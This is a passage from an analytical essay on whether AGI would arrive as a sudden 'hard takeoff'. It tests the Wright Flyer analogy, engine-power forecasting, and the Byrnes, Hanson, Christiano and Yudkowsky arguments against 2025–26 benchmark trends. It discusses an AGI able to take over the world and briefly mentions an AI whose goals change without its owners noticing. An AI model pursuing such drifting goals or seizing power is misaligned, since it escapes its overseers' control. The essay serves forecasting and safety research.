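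Even on load, the Flyer leads birds only if we ignore distance. On its best flight it moved 64 kilograms 260 metres. An albatross bringing a kilogram of food to its chick matches this, in kilograms times metres, after about 17 kilometres, which takes 23 minutes at its average speed. The Flyer's load was also less than a quarter of its empty weight, whereas the harpy eagle can reportedly lift more than three-quarters of its own weight. The Wrights' 1910 machine weighed 363 kilograms empty and 567 fully loaded, according to AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright model B* (2020), so in seven years the load had tripled to about 200 kilograms, more than half the empty weight.

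Aircraft overtook birds at different times on different measures. They were faster than any bird in level flight within about ten years, but energy efficiency took far longer. AI Impacts (2020) compared the efficiency of two animals with that of a range of machines, and the midpoints of its estimates for the machines rise fairly steadily over time. The Flyer had about 2% of the albatross's efficiency, the Wrights' 1910 machine had 4%, and the Vickers Vimy, a bomber from the end of the First World War, had 8%. The P-51 Mustang, a fighter of the 1940s, had 17%, and the Boeing 747-400, an airliner of the late 1980s, had 28%.

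Katja Grace, introducing these results in *Flights of wonder*, wrote that "Evolution mostly won." In 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr S, an uncrewed solar-powered aircraft that is around fifty times as efficient as the albatross. That reversal is a reason to be cautious about the comparison. The scores leave out the energy that the Zephyr takes from sunlight and the albatross takes from the wind, so they partly reflect how well each uses energy from its surroundings. AI Impacts calls the comparison weak evidence, because the sample is small and nobody designed these machines, or bred these animals, purely to save energy.

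*Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, a research plan, proposed measuring how long engineers take to reach half of evolution's best performance, then to match, double and triple it. This is close to the question that matters for a takeoff. The first aeroplane passed all four levels at once for load, but for energy, engineers needed more than eighty years to get from 2% to 28%.

### Balloons, gliders and Langley's model

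Balloons are better predecessors than birds for judging whether 1903 brought a jump in load, because they already held the record for lifting weight into the air. In November 1783 the Montgolfier brothers' hot-air balloon carried two men about nine kilometres over Paris. In 1900 Count Zeppelin's first airship, which had engines, carried five people over Lake Constance. The Flyer carried a smaller load than either.

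A supporter of the analogy could restrict the measure to heavier-than-air machines, in which case the predecessors are gliders. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer who studied birds carefully, built gliders with curved wings in the 1890s, and Flying411, an aviation website, says they directly influenced the Wrights. Lilienthal glided up to about 250 metres before he died in a crash in 1896. His gliders carried one man, as the Flyer did, and the Flyer's longest flight was only about ten metres longer than his longest glides.

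Even if the supporter restricts the measure again, to machines with engines, engineers still built one roughly the size of a large albatross on the way to larger aircraft. In May 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew a steam-powered model for about a kilometre over the Potomac River. The model carried no pilot or cargo. It had a wingspan of about four metres and weighed about 11 kilograms, so it was a little wider than a large albatross and no heavier.

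The Flyer's load was a clear jump on only one measure, the weight carried by a powered heavier-than-air machine. This had been close to zero, so it is more like the number of Xootr scooters than the power of explosives. The broader measure, how much weight people could lift into the air by any means, did not change.

The Wrights' achievement was mainly in control. Earlier pioneers had steered by shifting their body weight. According to 1440, a digest site, the Wrights instead twisted the wingtips in opposite directions, added a rudder to correct the unwanted turning this caused, and built a wind tunnel in 1901 to produce their own data after their early gliders performed badly. In October 1905 Wilbur flew about 39 kilometres in 39 minutes, 150 times as far as the longest flight of 1903. Distance therefore increased far more in the two years after the invention than on the day of it. The equivalent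 for AI would be rapid progress after the first AGI rather than a large gain at its arrival.

### Load as the price of a pilot

The first aeroplane could carry a person because most people don't count an aeroplane without one, such as Langley's model, as the invention of flight. The Wrights also wanted to fly, and in 1903 only a person on board could have controlled the machine. They therefore had to build something large enough to lift a man, who weighs far more than any bird can carry. The Flyer could carry 64 kilograms, enough for a slim pilot and very little else.

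To count as AGI, a machine must be as general as a person, so a first version that only just qualifies would be at human level. The Flyer's history gives no reason to expect it to go well beyond that. The cases would match only if AGI, by definition, had to do something humans can't, just as an aeroplane had to carry a load no bird can lift. Even so, a machine good enough to replace a person at every part of a job will probably be much better than the person at some parts, as any aircraft that could carry a pilot was bound to outlift an eagle. But these would be large gains on some skills, and the large-gains premise requires them on the work that matters most.

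The comparison does at least give us good reason to doubt that human intelligence is near a ceiling, and so to expect AI to pass it eventually. Birds never evolved to carry 64 kilograms because they had nothing to gain by it, and a body that could do it would have needed too much food. Their limit is therefore poor evidence of what is physically possible, and the same may be true of the limits of brains. Daniel Kokotajlo points out in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that a brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth even harder. A computer has none of these problems. But the comparison doesn't show whether the first AGI will surpass human intelligence.

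### When aircraft began to matter

The Wright Flyer never carried anything for anyone, and the world in 1904 was much as it had been in 1902. Christiano made this point in the 2021 discussion among AI researchers. He thought the Flyer had to become much better before it was important, and that aviation became more of an industry as planes improved.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a rough timetable for flight in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. In his view, the aeroplanes of 1910 were only for daredevils. Flight had a major effect on war within its first two decades and had completely transformed it after four. Commercial aircraft first carried mail, including the bank instructions and receipts on which global business depended, and later goods that were valuable for their weight, such as electronic devices and bluefin tuna. Mass air travel followed as people grew richer.

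The cost of moving a kilogram by air explains this order. While that cost was high, air transport was worthwhile only for items worth a great deal per kilogram, such as letters of credit, which weigh almost nothing. As the cost fell, it became worthwhile for more goods. The Flyer's load record was irrelevant, because shippers had no use for moving 64 kilograms 260 metres. They cared about cost, range and reliability, and on those measures the first aircraft was worse than a horse and cart.

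Software can spread much faster than aeroplanes, which need factories, airfields and trained pilots, so the sixteen years between Kitty Hawk and the first non-stop Atlantic crossing are a poor guide to how long AGI would take to matter. They are better evidence that the first machine of its kind can beat nature on an impressive-sounding measure and still not be good enough for anything people want done.

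### Engine power and the date of the first flight

The most useful numbers in this history may be those about engines. Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, asked whether someone in the late nineteenth century could have predicted when flight would arrive. He suggested that the deciding quantity was an engine's power divided by its weight. An engine that produces at least as much power per kilogram as a bird's flight muscles should make a flying machine possible in principle, and working out the remaining details might then take only a few years.

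Kokotajlo reports that he had this idea before seeing any data. Partway through a first draft, he looked up the Flyer's engine and found that its power-to-weight ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for engines throughout the period. The ratio rose over time, and the first flight came at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented flight, but not in which decade.

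Nanjajjar couldn't find power or weight figures for many of the engines, though Kokotajlo thinks any outstanding one would have been mentioned somewhere. Many of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which understates those engines' power for their weight. The comparison also covers only one invention, which Kokotajlo calls weak evidence. He wanted somebody to check other cases where people had tried to build something nature already had.

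In December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew, Langley's full-sized aircraft fell into the Potomac for the second time that autumn. Its engine produced around 50 horsepower, about four times as much as the Wrights' engine for a broadly similar weight, so someone judging by engines alone would have expected Langley to fly first. His failure shows that power alone wasn't enough. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's claim, which is only that stronger engines make a workable design easier to find.

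Kokotajlo makes a similar prediction for AI, based on the computing power needed to train a neural network the size of a human brain for the length of a human life. If flight is a good guide, human-level AI should become feasible within a few years of that much computing power becoming available, even if brains remain mysterious. Doubters could list many things that brains do and networks don't. People in 1900 could have made a similar list about birds, which soared in ways that nobody then understood, yet aeroplanes flew without most of the items on it.

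This undermines part of the hard takeoff argument. If a steadily rising quantity determines when an invention becomes possible, people can predict its arrival to within a decade or so, even though it happens on a particular day. The discrete-invention premise would be true in a weak sense, but the invention would not be much of a surprise.

The engine data may also explain why the Flyer performed so poorly. The Wrights succeeded about as soon as engines made flight possible, so they had no power to spare. If nobody had worked out how to control an aircraft until 1930, the first aeroplane would have had a far better engine and might have crossed a country in its first year. The quality of a first version depends partly on how much later the last idea arrives than everything else it needs. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about idle hardware uses the same reasoning, but flight does not support it,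 because the engine and the idea came at nearly the same time.

Brooks used the history of flight to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Kokotajlo. In his analogy, early work on AI produced balloons, kites and gliders, deep learning solved the engine problem, and reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon. Improving aeroplanes would never get anyone to the Moon, because that takes rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks admitted that he chose the analogy to fit beliefs he already held. Both analogies draw on the same history, so that history can't show which is right. Brooks and Kokotajlo disagree about whether human-level intelligence is more like flying or more like leaving the Earth, and only knowledge of intelligence could settle that.

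### Are first versions always poor?

Opponents of a sudden takeoff often cite the Wright Flyer too. In the 2021 discussion, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarised Christiano's view roughly as follows. Things do happen for the first time, but on a small scale and in poor prototypes, such as the Flyer or GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models. By the time they have a large effect on the world, as commercial aircraft did decades after Kitty Hawk, a great deal of investment and research has gone into them.

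Bensinger accepted that the first AGI will be poor compared with later AGIs, but he argued that the objection also requires it to be unimpressive at thinking compared with the AI systems just before it. The history of prototypes doesn't show that. As in his story about the bomb, he thought that what a first version can do depends on physics. No general rule about first versions predicts both the weakness of the first aircraft and the power of the first nuclear weapon, which destroyed a city.

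Bensinger is right that no law of physics requires first versions to be weak, but they tend to be weak for an ordinary reason. Inventors try repeatedly and succeed at about the earliest moment when anything works at all, so the first success usually barely works. The Wright Flyer fits this pattern very well. The atomic bomb is an exception because a chain reaction has a threshold, so there was no feeble version to find first.

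General intelligence seems to have a weak form, because people differ greatly in ability and a person of modest ability can still learn unfamiliar subjects. A machine might therefore be general and still rather bad at science. This makes general intelligence look more like flight than fission, though there could still be a threshold for machines at some point above or below human level.

It is also hard to decide which event in AI corresponds to Kitty Hawk. Cotra's summary puts GPT-1 among the prototypes. If that is right, AGI corresponds to something like the jet airliner, which was enormously capable but followed fifty years of other aircraft, each not much worse than the next. If AGI corresponds to the Flyer, it may have few real predecessors, but we should expect it to be weak. The argument for a hard takeoff needs a first version that is both powerful and far ahead of whatever came before.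 The atomic bomb fits that description, but the Flyer was neither powerful nor far ahead, except in the load it could carry, and only if we leave out balloons.

### Planes and "bird jobs"

In 2022 Alexey Guzey published a satire, parts of which he credited to the language model GPT-3, about a writer who is unimpressed by aircraft. The writer calls birds "general flight" machines and planes "artificial flight" machines, and considers the planes hopelessly specialised. The writer objects that no plane has ever seized a goat and thrown it off a cliff, as an eagle can, and that no plane can push a rival's eggs out of a nest like a newly hatched cuckoo or hold steady in a storm like a hummingbird. The writer concludes that bird jobs, such as carrying messages and hunting, are safe for the foreseeable future, and that pigeons worried about competition can learn to supervise the planes.

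Guzey was making fun of people who dismiss AI by naming things it can't do. The joke works because each test is real, planes fail it, and nobody cares. One reader observed that engineers probably could build a machine that hunts goats, but nobody has a reason to.

The same weakness affects the comparison in the other direction. Aircraft beat birds on the first day if the test is load, but birds kept the lead in energy efficiency for about a century and are still better at hunting goats. Supporters of the hard takeoff argument chose load knowing what the result would be, as Guzey's narrator did with goat-hunting. An honest test would be based on what people wanted flight for. In 1903 that was probably crossing a useful distance safely, which the Flyer couldn't do.

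Guzey's joke about general flight makes a serious point, perhaps unintentionally, which is that aircraft are specialised. A bird can take off from a branch, find its own food, heal a damaged wing and raise young, and no aircraft has anything near that range of abilities. An aircraft that lifts more than a bird is like a calculator that beats a mathematician at long division, or a chess program that beats the world champion. Machines have exceeded people on single measures like these for decades, and nobody calls them AGI. The counterpart of AGI would be a machine that could do everything a bird does. No one has built one, largely because no one would pay for it. AI companies are spending a great deal on generality, and the early history of aircraft contains no example of engineers trying to achieve it.

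## Whether AGI would be invented at a particular moment

The premise that AGI would be invented at a particular moment supports the hard takeoff argument only if one discovery, or a few close together, will account for most of the difference between AGI and what came before it.

According to Bensinger, progress towards AI that can do science might consist of a few events in which people learn to do something they previously had no idea how to do, and can suddenly make much better use of the computers they already have. Or it might consist of a great many events that each matter little. A single advance often follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. Hundreds of small S-curves added together look like steady progress, while one very large S-curve looks like a sudden jump. Bensinger acknowledged that large historical changes usually come from many small ones,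 and that inventions like nuclear weapons are rare.

### Reasons to expect a few big discoveries

Intelligence may rest on one fairly simple method. A human brain can learn law, chemistry and carpentry, so people evidently don't need a separate mechanism for each. The instructions for growing that brain also fit in the human genome, along with those for the rest of the body, which limits how complicated the brain's basic design can be. If researchers found a method like this, an AI that used it would gain ability in many fields at once.

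Yudkowsky calls this kind of discovery an "insight". In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a 2013 collection of the two men's posts, he defines insights as knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. In 2021, he gave a more extreme example, saying that people with a textbook from the future could start from an empty file and set off a hard takeoff with five person-years of work. On this view, nearly all the difficulty of building AGI is in finding out what to write.

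But a short method can still contain several ideas that people discover decades apart. So although the size of the genome limits how much there is to discover, we can't infer much from it about how many separate discoveries it will take.

The first key innovations in a technology also tend to be more abrupt than later ones. The early steps in aviation were large, but airliners now improve only modestly from year to year. If AGI comes at the start of its own line of development, the big steps will happen just before it arrives. If it comes from further work on present AI, many of the big steps have already happened, including backpropagation, which is how neural networks learn from their errors. A jump would then need another cause, such as a company suddenly deciding to spend far more on training, and it would be odd if nobody had thought that worthwhile earlier.

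The computer scientist Stuart Russell has listed four abilities that he thinks general intelligence will need: understanding language, learning cumulatively, discovering new kinds of action and managing one's own thinking. One reader of Russell's list remarked that thirty years earlier it would have included recognising objects, and sixty years earlier efficient logical reasoning. So researchers have already developed some of the necessary abilities one at a time, without a takeoff. The same reader suggested that Christiano would expect a system with all but one of the abilities to be fairly capable, while MIRI would expect it to be much weaker than a system with all of them. If MIRI is right, the last ability could matter far more than the others, even if it was no harder to discover.

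### Byrnes's undiscovered core

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes a much more detailed case in *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (2025). He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found and that language models lack. He counts a system as AGI only if it could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of revenue a year without human help. He doesn't expect language models ever to do this, whatever their developers add to them, but he doesn't argue for that claim in the essay and says he could be wrong.

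Byrnes's evidence that the core exists is the human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He thinks it uses more or less the same learning method throughout. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but the theories conflict, and the simulations based on them are toy models. A complete and correct theory would let somebody write a program that does what the cortex does. Nobody has written such a program, so he concludes that something important is still missing.

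Byrnes illustrates his view by asking how AI will enter a new field, such as industrial design. Many economists expect people to do the research needed to adapt AI to the field. Many of those who expect language models to become AGI think AI will eventually do that research. Byrnes thinks nobody will need to do it. He points out that eight billion people have basically the same brain design, and one who wants to do industrial design simply learns how.

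His estimates are far from those of most researchers:

- Training a human-level AGI from scratch might take a single gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computation that went into training language models in 2022.
- Getting from the first impressive version of the new method to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. By his reading, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, has AI doing millions of person-years of research to cover the same distance.
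- That period might last between zero and two years. At the low end, a single training run would cover the whole distance, perhaps within a week.
- The new method will probably arrive 5 to 25 years from 2025, though he puts little weight on these numbers.

Byrnes's training run would take a thousandth of the 2 × 10²⁵ operations he uses as an estimate for GPT-4, or 2 × 10²². A commenter on his essay put the price of 3 × 10²³ operations at about $200,000, so that run would cost around $13,000. If Byrnes is right, everything AGI needs except the idea is already cheap. Unlike the Wrights, its inventor would have far more power than needed, so the first version could be very good.

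Byrnes argues that little work would separate an impressive system from a superintelligent one. He says that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human writing, which produces useful abilities early but stops helping somewhere near the limit of what people already know. An AI that learned as the brain does would have to develop its abilities on its own. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, and going far beyond it took little more. He also points out that language models can do a great deal, and that a new method will attract little money or attention until it can do things they can't, so most of the work on it would happen while few people were watching.

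AGI arrives suddenly in his account partly because he starts counting his 0 to 30 person-years when the method first beats language models at something important, which leaves out years of obscure research. That starting point is reasonable for estimating how much warning the world will get. But if the obscure research consisted of many small steps, AGI would be a gradual invention that became important suddenly, and the discrete-invention premise would be false in its strict sense. As language models improve, the new method also has to be more capable before the count starts, so less progress remains after that point even if the method itself is no different.

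### Would weaker versions come first?

Byrnes replies to the objection that somebody would already have found such a powerful method. He concedes that long-overlooked breakthroughs with extreme profit potential are rare, but gives as examples wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions. Suitcases and bats are weak examples, because nobody was spending billions to improve them. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis better supports the idea that a simple solution can take a long time to find. Mathematicians have long wanted a proof, and there is a million-dollar prize for one, but when it comes it may turn out to be short.

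He argues that language models will help researchers find the new method the way programming tools and search engines have always helped, rather than discover it themselves. This was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now, and it depends on his belief that language models won't become good independent researchers.

In a reply to the essay, a commenter named Ryan expects a weak version of any new method to come first, and people to combine it with language models and run it on huge computer clusters. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will have used a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He also argues that a method with a simple core can still take a long time to find. A thirty-page guide could explain much of what makes modern language models work, but the field took many years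 to learn what would go in it.

Ryan also disputes the lesson drawn from AlphaZero. He estimates that its skill rose by two to four standard deviations, measured among human Go players, for every tenfold increase in computation. Going from a skilled amateur to well above the world champion is about 5.5 standard deviations, so he estimates that it took 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when systems are near the level of the best humans. If that rate held across all 5.5 standard deviations, the gain would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

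How long that takes depends on how much computation the new method needs at first. If the first version to reach a skilled human's level runs on one gaming card, a company with a large data centre could give it 300 times as much computation within hours. If the first version already needs the whole data centre, the company would have to build more data centres, which takes years. Byrnes's case for a sharp takeoff therefore depends heavily on his estimate of the computing power required, which is a guess based on his own view of what computations the brain performs.

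Another commenter argued that because natural selection keeps a change only if it is useful at the time, the brain's method probably consists of many innovations that each helped a little. If there are twenty, researchers might find a few, build an AGI that was very expensive to run or no better than an unskilled worker, and then spend years finding the rest. The commenter admitted that one of the twenty might still provide most of the value. Somebody else pointed out that people who copy a finished machine don't have to follow the order in which it developed. Engineers invented the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that worked, but a person copying a modern one piece by piece may get nothing until the last piece is in place.

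Byrnes answered that the early pieces might well produce something, but nothing impressive, because language models would already do it better. He is probably right that a crude version would attract little notice. But his argument also requires the last few pieces to be quick to find, and they could be slow to find even if the crude version went unnoticed. He expects speed because he can't think of any bottleneck that would let the method do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Ryan answers that efficiency could be the bottleneck, since the method might start out needing a thousand times as much computation as a brain and improve only slowly. Language models have improved in roughly this way, through a long series of efficiency gains. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes said that people exaggerate this history, and that the true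 part of it comes from language models' dependence on data and computing power, which brain-like AI wouldn't share.

### Hanson's many parts

Hanson expects general intelligence to come from the slow accumulation of parts. One of his examples in the debate with Yudkowsky is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. If a few key insights were enough, the team should have pulled far ahead of everyone, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

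In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, yet nobody understands very deeply why it works. Nobody worries that a genius will discover the theory of cities and build one that makes all others worthless, because a good city depends on getting many details right. He thinks the same is true of minds, whose parts depend on one another in complicated ways. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks academic fields often reduce their subjects to simple essences, while organisms and industries progress through lots of little things, and he expects intelligence to be more like organisms and industries.

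The comparison with a city suits a mind's knowledge better than its way of learning. A chemist's knowledge has many parts and took centuries to accumulate, but the chemist was born with none of it and learned it with a brain much like everyone else's. So Hanson and Byrnes could both be right, Hanson about knowledge and Byrnes about learning.

Their argument about Cyc was partly about this distinction. Cyc was Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Lenat thought that AI researchers overrated the design of their systems, and that the systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge, only English words arranged in logical structures. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the debate's predictions in hindsight, lists Cyc among the relatively easy ones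 to judge. Language models succeeded where Cyc didn't, without anyone entering their facts by hand.

Still, language models owe a great deal to the vast amount of text they train on, as Byrnes himself insists, so Lenat was right that knowledge mattered but wrong about how a machine would acquire it. More recent history is also mixed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as a hundred or so small improvements on GPT-3, which is how Hanson would expect progress to happen. But both models use the transformer, a network design from 2017 whose central idea is simple, and GPT-4 used far more computation than GPT-3. A simple idea can start a line of development that takes years of detailed work.

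Hanson has consistently doubted that a small team with tiny resources will find one big innovation in AI architecture and that its AI will then improve very quickly, a scenario he describes in a passage quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016). In 2023, according to *What are reasonable AI fears*, he gave such a story much less than a one per cent chance. He said that very uneven advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are all rare. In the story he was estimating, the AI's goals also change radically without its owners noticing, so his figure isn't an estimate for sudden invention alone.

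Multiplying the probabilities of several rare features gives a tiny number, but that number is the chance of them occurring together only if they are independent. A simple general method of learning, if one exists, would make progress very uneven and improve many abilities at once, both because it is simple and general. It also wouldn't have to stay secret for long if it went from obscurity to superintelligence in a few months.

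### Hard work, crowded fields and secrets

Christiano relies less on a theory of the mind and more on two regularities, which he offered in the 2021 discussion. The first is that it generally takes a lot of work to make anything valuable, which he called a strong fact about technology. The second is that more people work on a result the more valuable it would be, which he called a slightly weaker fact about society. If both hold, many people will already have searched any field where a very valuable result is possible, and they will have found the easy results. The remaining results will take a lot of work, and some of that work will produce slightly worse versions first.

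He had made a similar argument about investment in 2018. If a company can raise the money to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train one that would only transform the world, and made enormous profits for those six months. Investors should therefore have funded the weaker system first.

Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but said that Christiano's argument needed further premises. The work might need twenty or two hundred people, not a hundred billion dollars, and core research teams often stop benefiting from new members once they have about fifty. Smaller investments would also have to bring large benefits early, which they won't if there is a threshold. A system with nineteen of twenty critical insights might not have 95% of the final system's ability. He cited Bitcoin as an example,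 because nobody had released a currency with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year earlier.

The two men also disagreed about how common secrets are, meaning important facts that few or no people know and that give their discoverers an advantage. Yudkowsky thought valuable secrets could remain even in fields that people cared about. He understood Christiano to believe that the Wright brothers could have had one only because their industry was tiny and the first aeroplane was nearly worthless. Yudkowsky regards AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as a break in the trend. Christiano explains it in a similar way to the Wright brothers' success, saying that few people had spent much on computer Go before, so a well-funded team could improve it quickly. He expected AI progress to become smoother as the field grew, and AGI to be the product of a giant industry.

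Bensinger doubted that competition could make sudden AGI as unlikely as Christiano thought. Even in a perfectly efficient market, investors don't know everything. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's last theorem in secret for seven years, and if physics had allowed one person to build an atomic bomb that way, somebody might have done it. The bomb needed rare materials and a huge engineering project because of how fission works, regardless of what investors thought. Bensinger said he would understand if Christiano had a detailed picture of how present methods lead to AGI, but he was puzzled by the idea that competition alone could push the probability down to something like 5%.

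Shah answered with a version of his base-rate argument. He argued that some unknown common reason keeps new facts from having large immediate effects in most fields, and probably in AI too. Bensinger accepted the form of this argument but thought Shah relied on it too heavily.

Yudkowsky also said that Apple could have paid almost anything for somebody 90% as good as Steve Jobs but never found one, even though there are billions of people, all built to nearly the same design. If near-equals are that scarce among humans, he saw no reason to expect them among AI projects. Christiano replied that he would rather predict AI from other technologies and from past AI, most of which improved gradually. Christiano's argument is stronger, because engineers can copy a design and make it 10% better, which nobody can do with a person.

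AI companies spend most of their money on language models and their relatives, so a cheap, large improvement to those models is unlikely to go unnoticed for long. Such an improvement could more easily be missed in an unfashionable area. But Byrnes can't claim that his area has been neglected, because he says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand how the cortex works. Their long failure suggests, by Christiano's reasoning, that the answer needs a lot of work, while Byrnes would take it to show only that the answer is hard to see.

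### What the trends of 2025 and 2026 show

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch scores OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167, a gain of 17 points in about thirteen months. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch put the trend since April 2024 at about 15 points a year. Its later data show a trend of 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026.

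AI Impacts' procedure for measuring jumps can be applied roughly to these figures. At 14 or 15 points a year, the index would have risen from 150 to between 165 and 166 by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra is one or two points above that, which is less than two months of progress at the earlier rate and far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Epoch did find that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, but the index didn't jump when its growth sped up.

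Scores on some individual tests have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (revised April 2026) gives 0.50% as the best score by a leading AI model when the test was released in March. The foundation later reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The GPT-6 Astra score is the fair one to compare with earlier models' scores because it used the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

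The July result makes a sudden invention less plausible than the March and September results alone would suggest, because a model from a different company was already about halfway there. A score near zero can also hide a lot of progress, as the dispute over emergent abilities showed, and a six-month-old test has no earlier trend from which to calculate a jump. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Those features raised the same model's score by 37 percentage points. This illustrates how much ability can depend on the parts around a central method, as Hanson would expect.

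METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave 214 minutes for GPT-5 and found that task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the longer period from 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR couldn't use these tasks to reliably distinguish a model that manages forty hours from one that manages four thousand. Its earlier results therefore show very fast progress, but not whether a jump has occurred since.

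If AGI comes from present methods, the smooth index should be quite reassuring. The systems on Epoch's graph would then be AGI's predecessors, and each has been only a little better than the one before. A jump would require progress to stop being gradual just as it reached AGI, when more people and money than ever were devoted to filling the gaps.

If AGI comes from a new method, the graph of frontier progress is nearly irrelevant. The undiscovered method Byrnes has in mind isn't on the graph and wouldn't affect the frontier until it overtook language models, so he would have predicted the same smooth line. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar point about the 2021 debate, in which both men expected steady growth until very near the end, so another year of it could do little to settle their disagreement.

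Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance that AGI will come from present methods, with a 2% chance of a large jump if it does, and a 20% chance that it will come from a new method, with a 40% chance of a jump. The total chance of a jump is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 9.6%, and most of it comes from the new method. If another year of smooth progress halves the 2%, the total falls only to 8.8%. But if language models improve so much that the chance of AGI coming from present methods rises to 90%, the total falls to 5.8%. In this example, how capable language models become matters more than how smoothly they improve.

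### Observations that would distinguish the two views

Byrnes's own test of AGI is whether a system can found a company and make it very large without human help. If a system built on language models does this, he is wrong about what they can do, and AGI will have come from a line of development that everybody could watch. If language models keep improving at tests for many years but still need people to keep large projects on track, his view becomes more likely, especially if extra money and computing power stop helping.

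A new kind of learner might also give early signs. Byrnes notes that deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no grammatical language to learn from, created their own, and he says that a language model trained without any grammatical language wouldn't do this. A small program that did would be strong evidence that somebody had found a different method. Its later progress would matter even more. Ryan's picture would be right if the program spent five years as a useful but limited tool while its developers made it cheaper and better, whereas going from a laboratory curiosity to expert work in several sciences within a year would mean Byrnes was right. Byrnes estimates that this evidence would come at most two years before superintelligence.

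Researchers can study how uneven AI progress is before AGI arrives. According to AI Impacts, Hanson would like to see examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and such examples could change his view of intelligence. One way to look for them is to take a modern system, remove one technique at a time and retrain it. If removing one particular technique returns performance to the level of ten years ago, while removing any of the others barely changes it, single discoveries matter more than Hanson thinks. The test would have to compare performance at a fixed amount of computation, because otherwise a technique that merely lets developers use more chips would look like an insight.

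The amount of computation used to train a new system is also the best clue to whether it came from a discrete invention. Progress with present methods has mostly come with larger training runs and many small gains in efficiency, so it can be traced through the computation used. A system that beat the best language models on a wide range of unrelated tasks, after training with a thousandth of the computation, would be very hard to explain as another small improvement.

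## How much general intelligence would add

A machine could be more capable than a human because it thinks better and so needs fewer steps to reach a good idea, or because it thinks the same thoughts faster. How much either advantage achieves depends on what else the work requires. Better thinking may help a doctor recognize that a leg isn't broken, but if it is, thinking twice as fast won't make it heal any sooner.

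The large-gains premise is about what AGI would achieve, but most of the evidence for it is about how well a machine could think. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) ranked better-designed minds as the best way to add thought, followed by larger or faster minds and then more minds. His main reason was that no number of chimpanzees could replace one human scientist. He also guessed, admitting that his reasoning was loose, that a group of researchers with brains four times as large would achieve more than a group with four times as many ordinary researchers.

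### Humans and chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only several million years ago, and human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains. Yet humans have invented writing and landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees have done neither. If a modest change in the brain had such large effects, a machine modestly better than a human might be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees.

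Yudkowsky thinks the fourfold difference in brain size shows very little on its own, though people who use this argument often emphasise it. If enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, were enough to produce a human, natural selection would probably have produced humans much sooner, because it can change the size of an organ quickly. He thinks most of the difference is in how the brain works. The size comparison does show that human intelligence didn't require a brain a hundred times larger, which counts against the view that every modest gain in intelligence needs an enormous increase in hardware.

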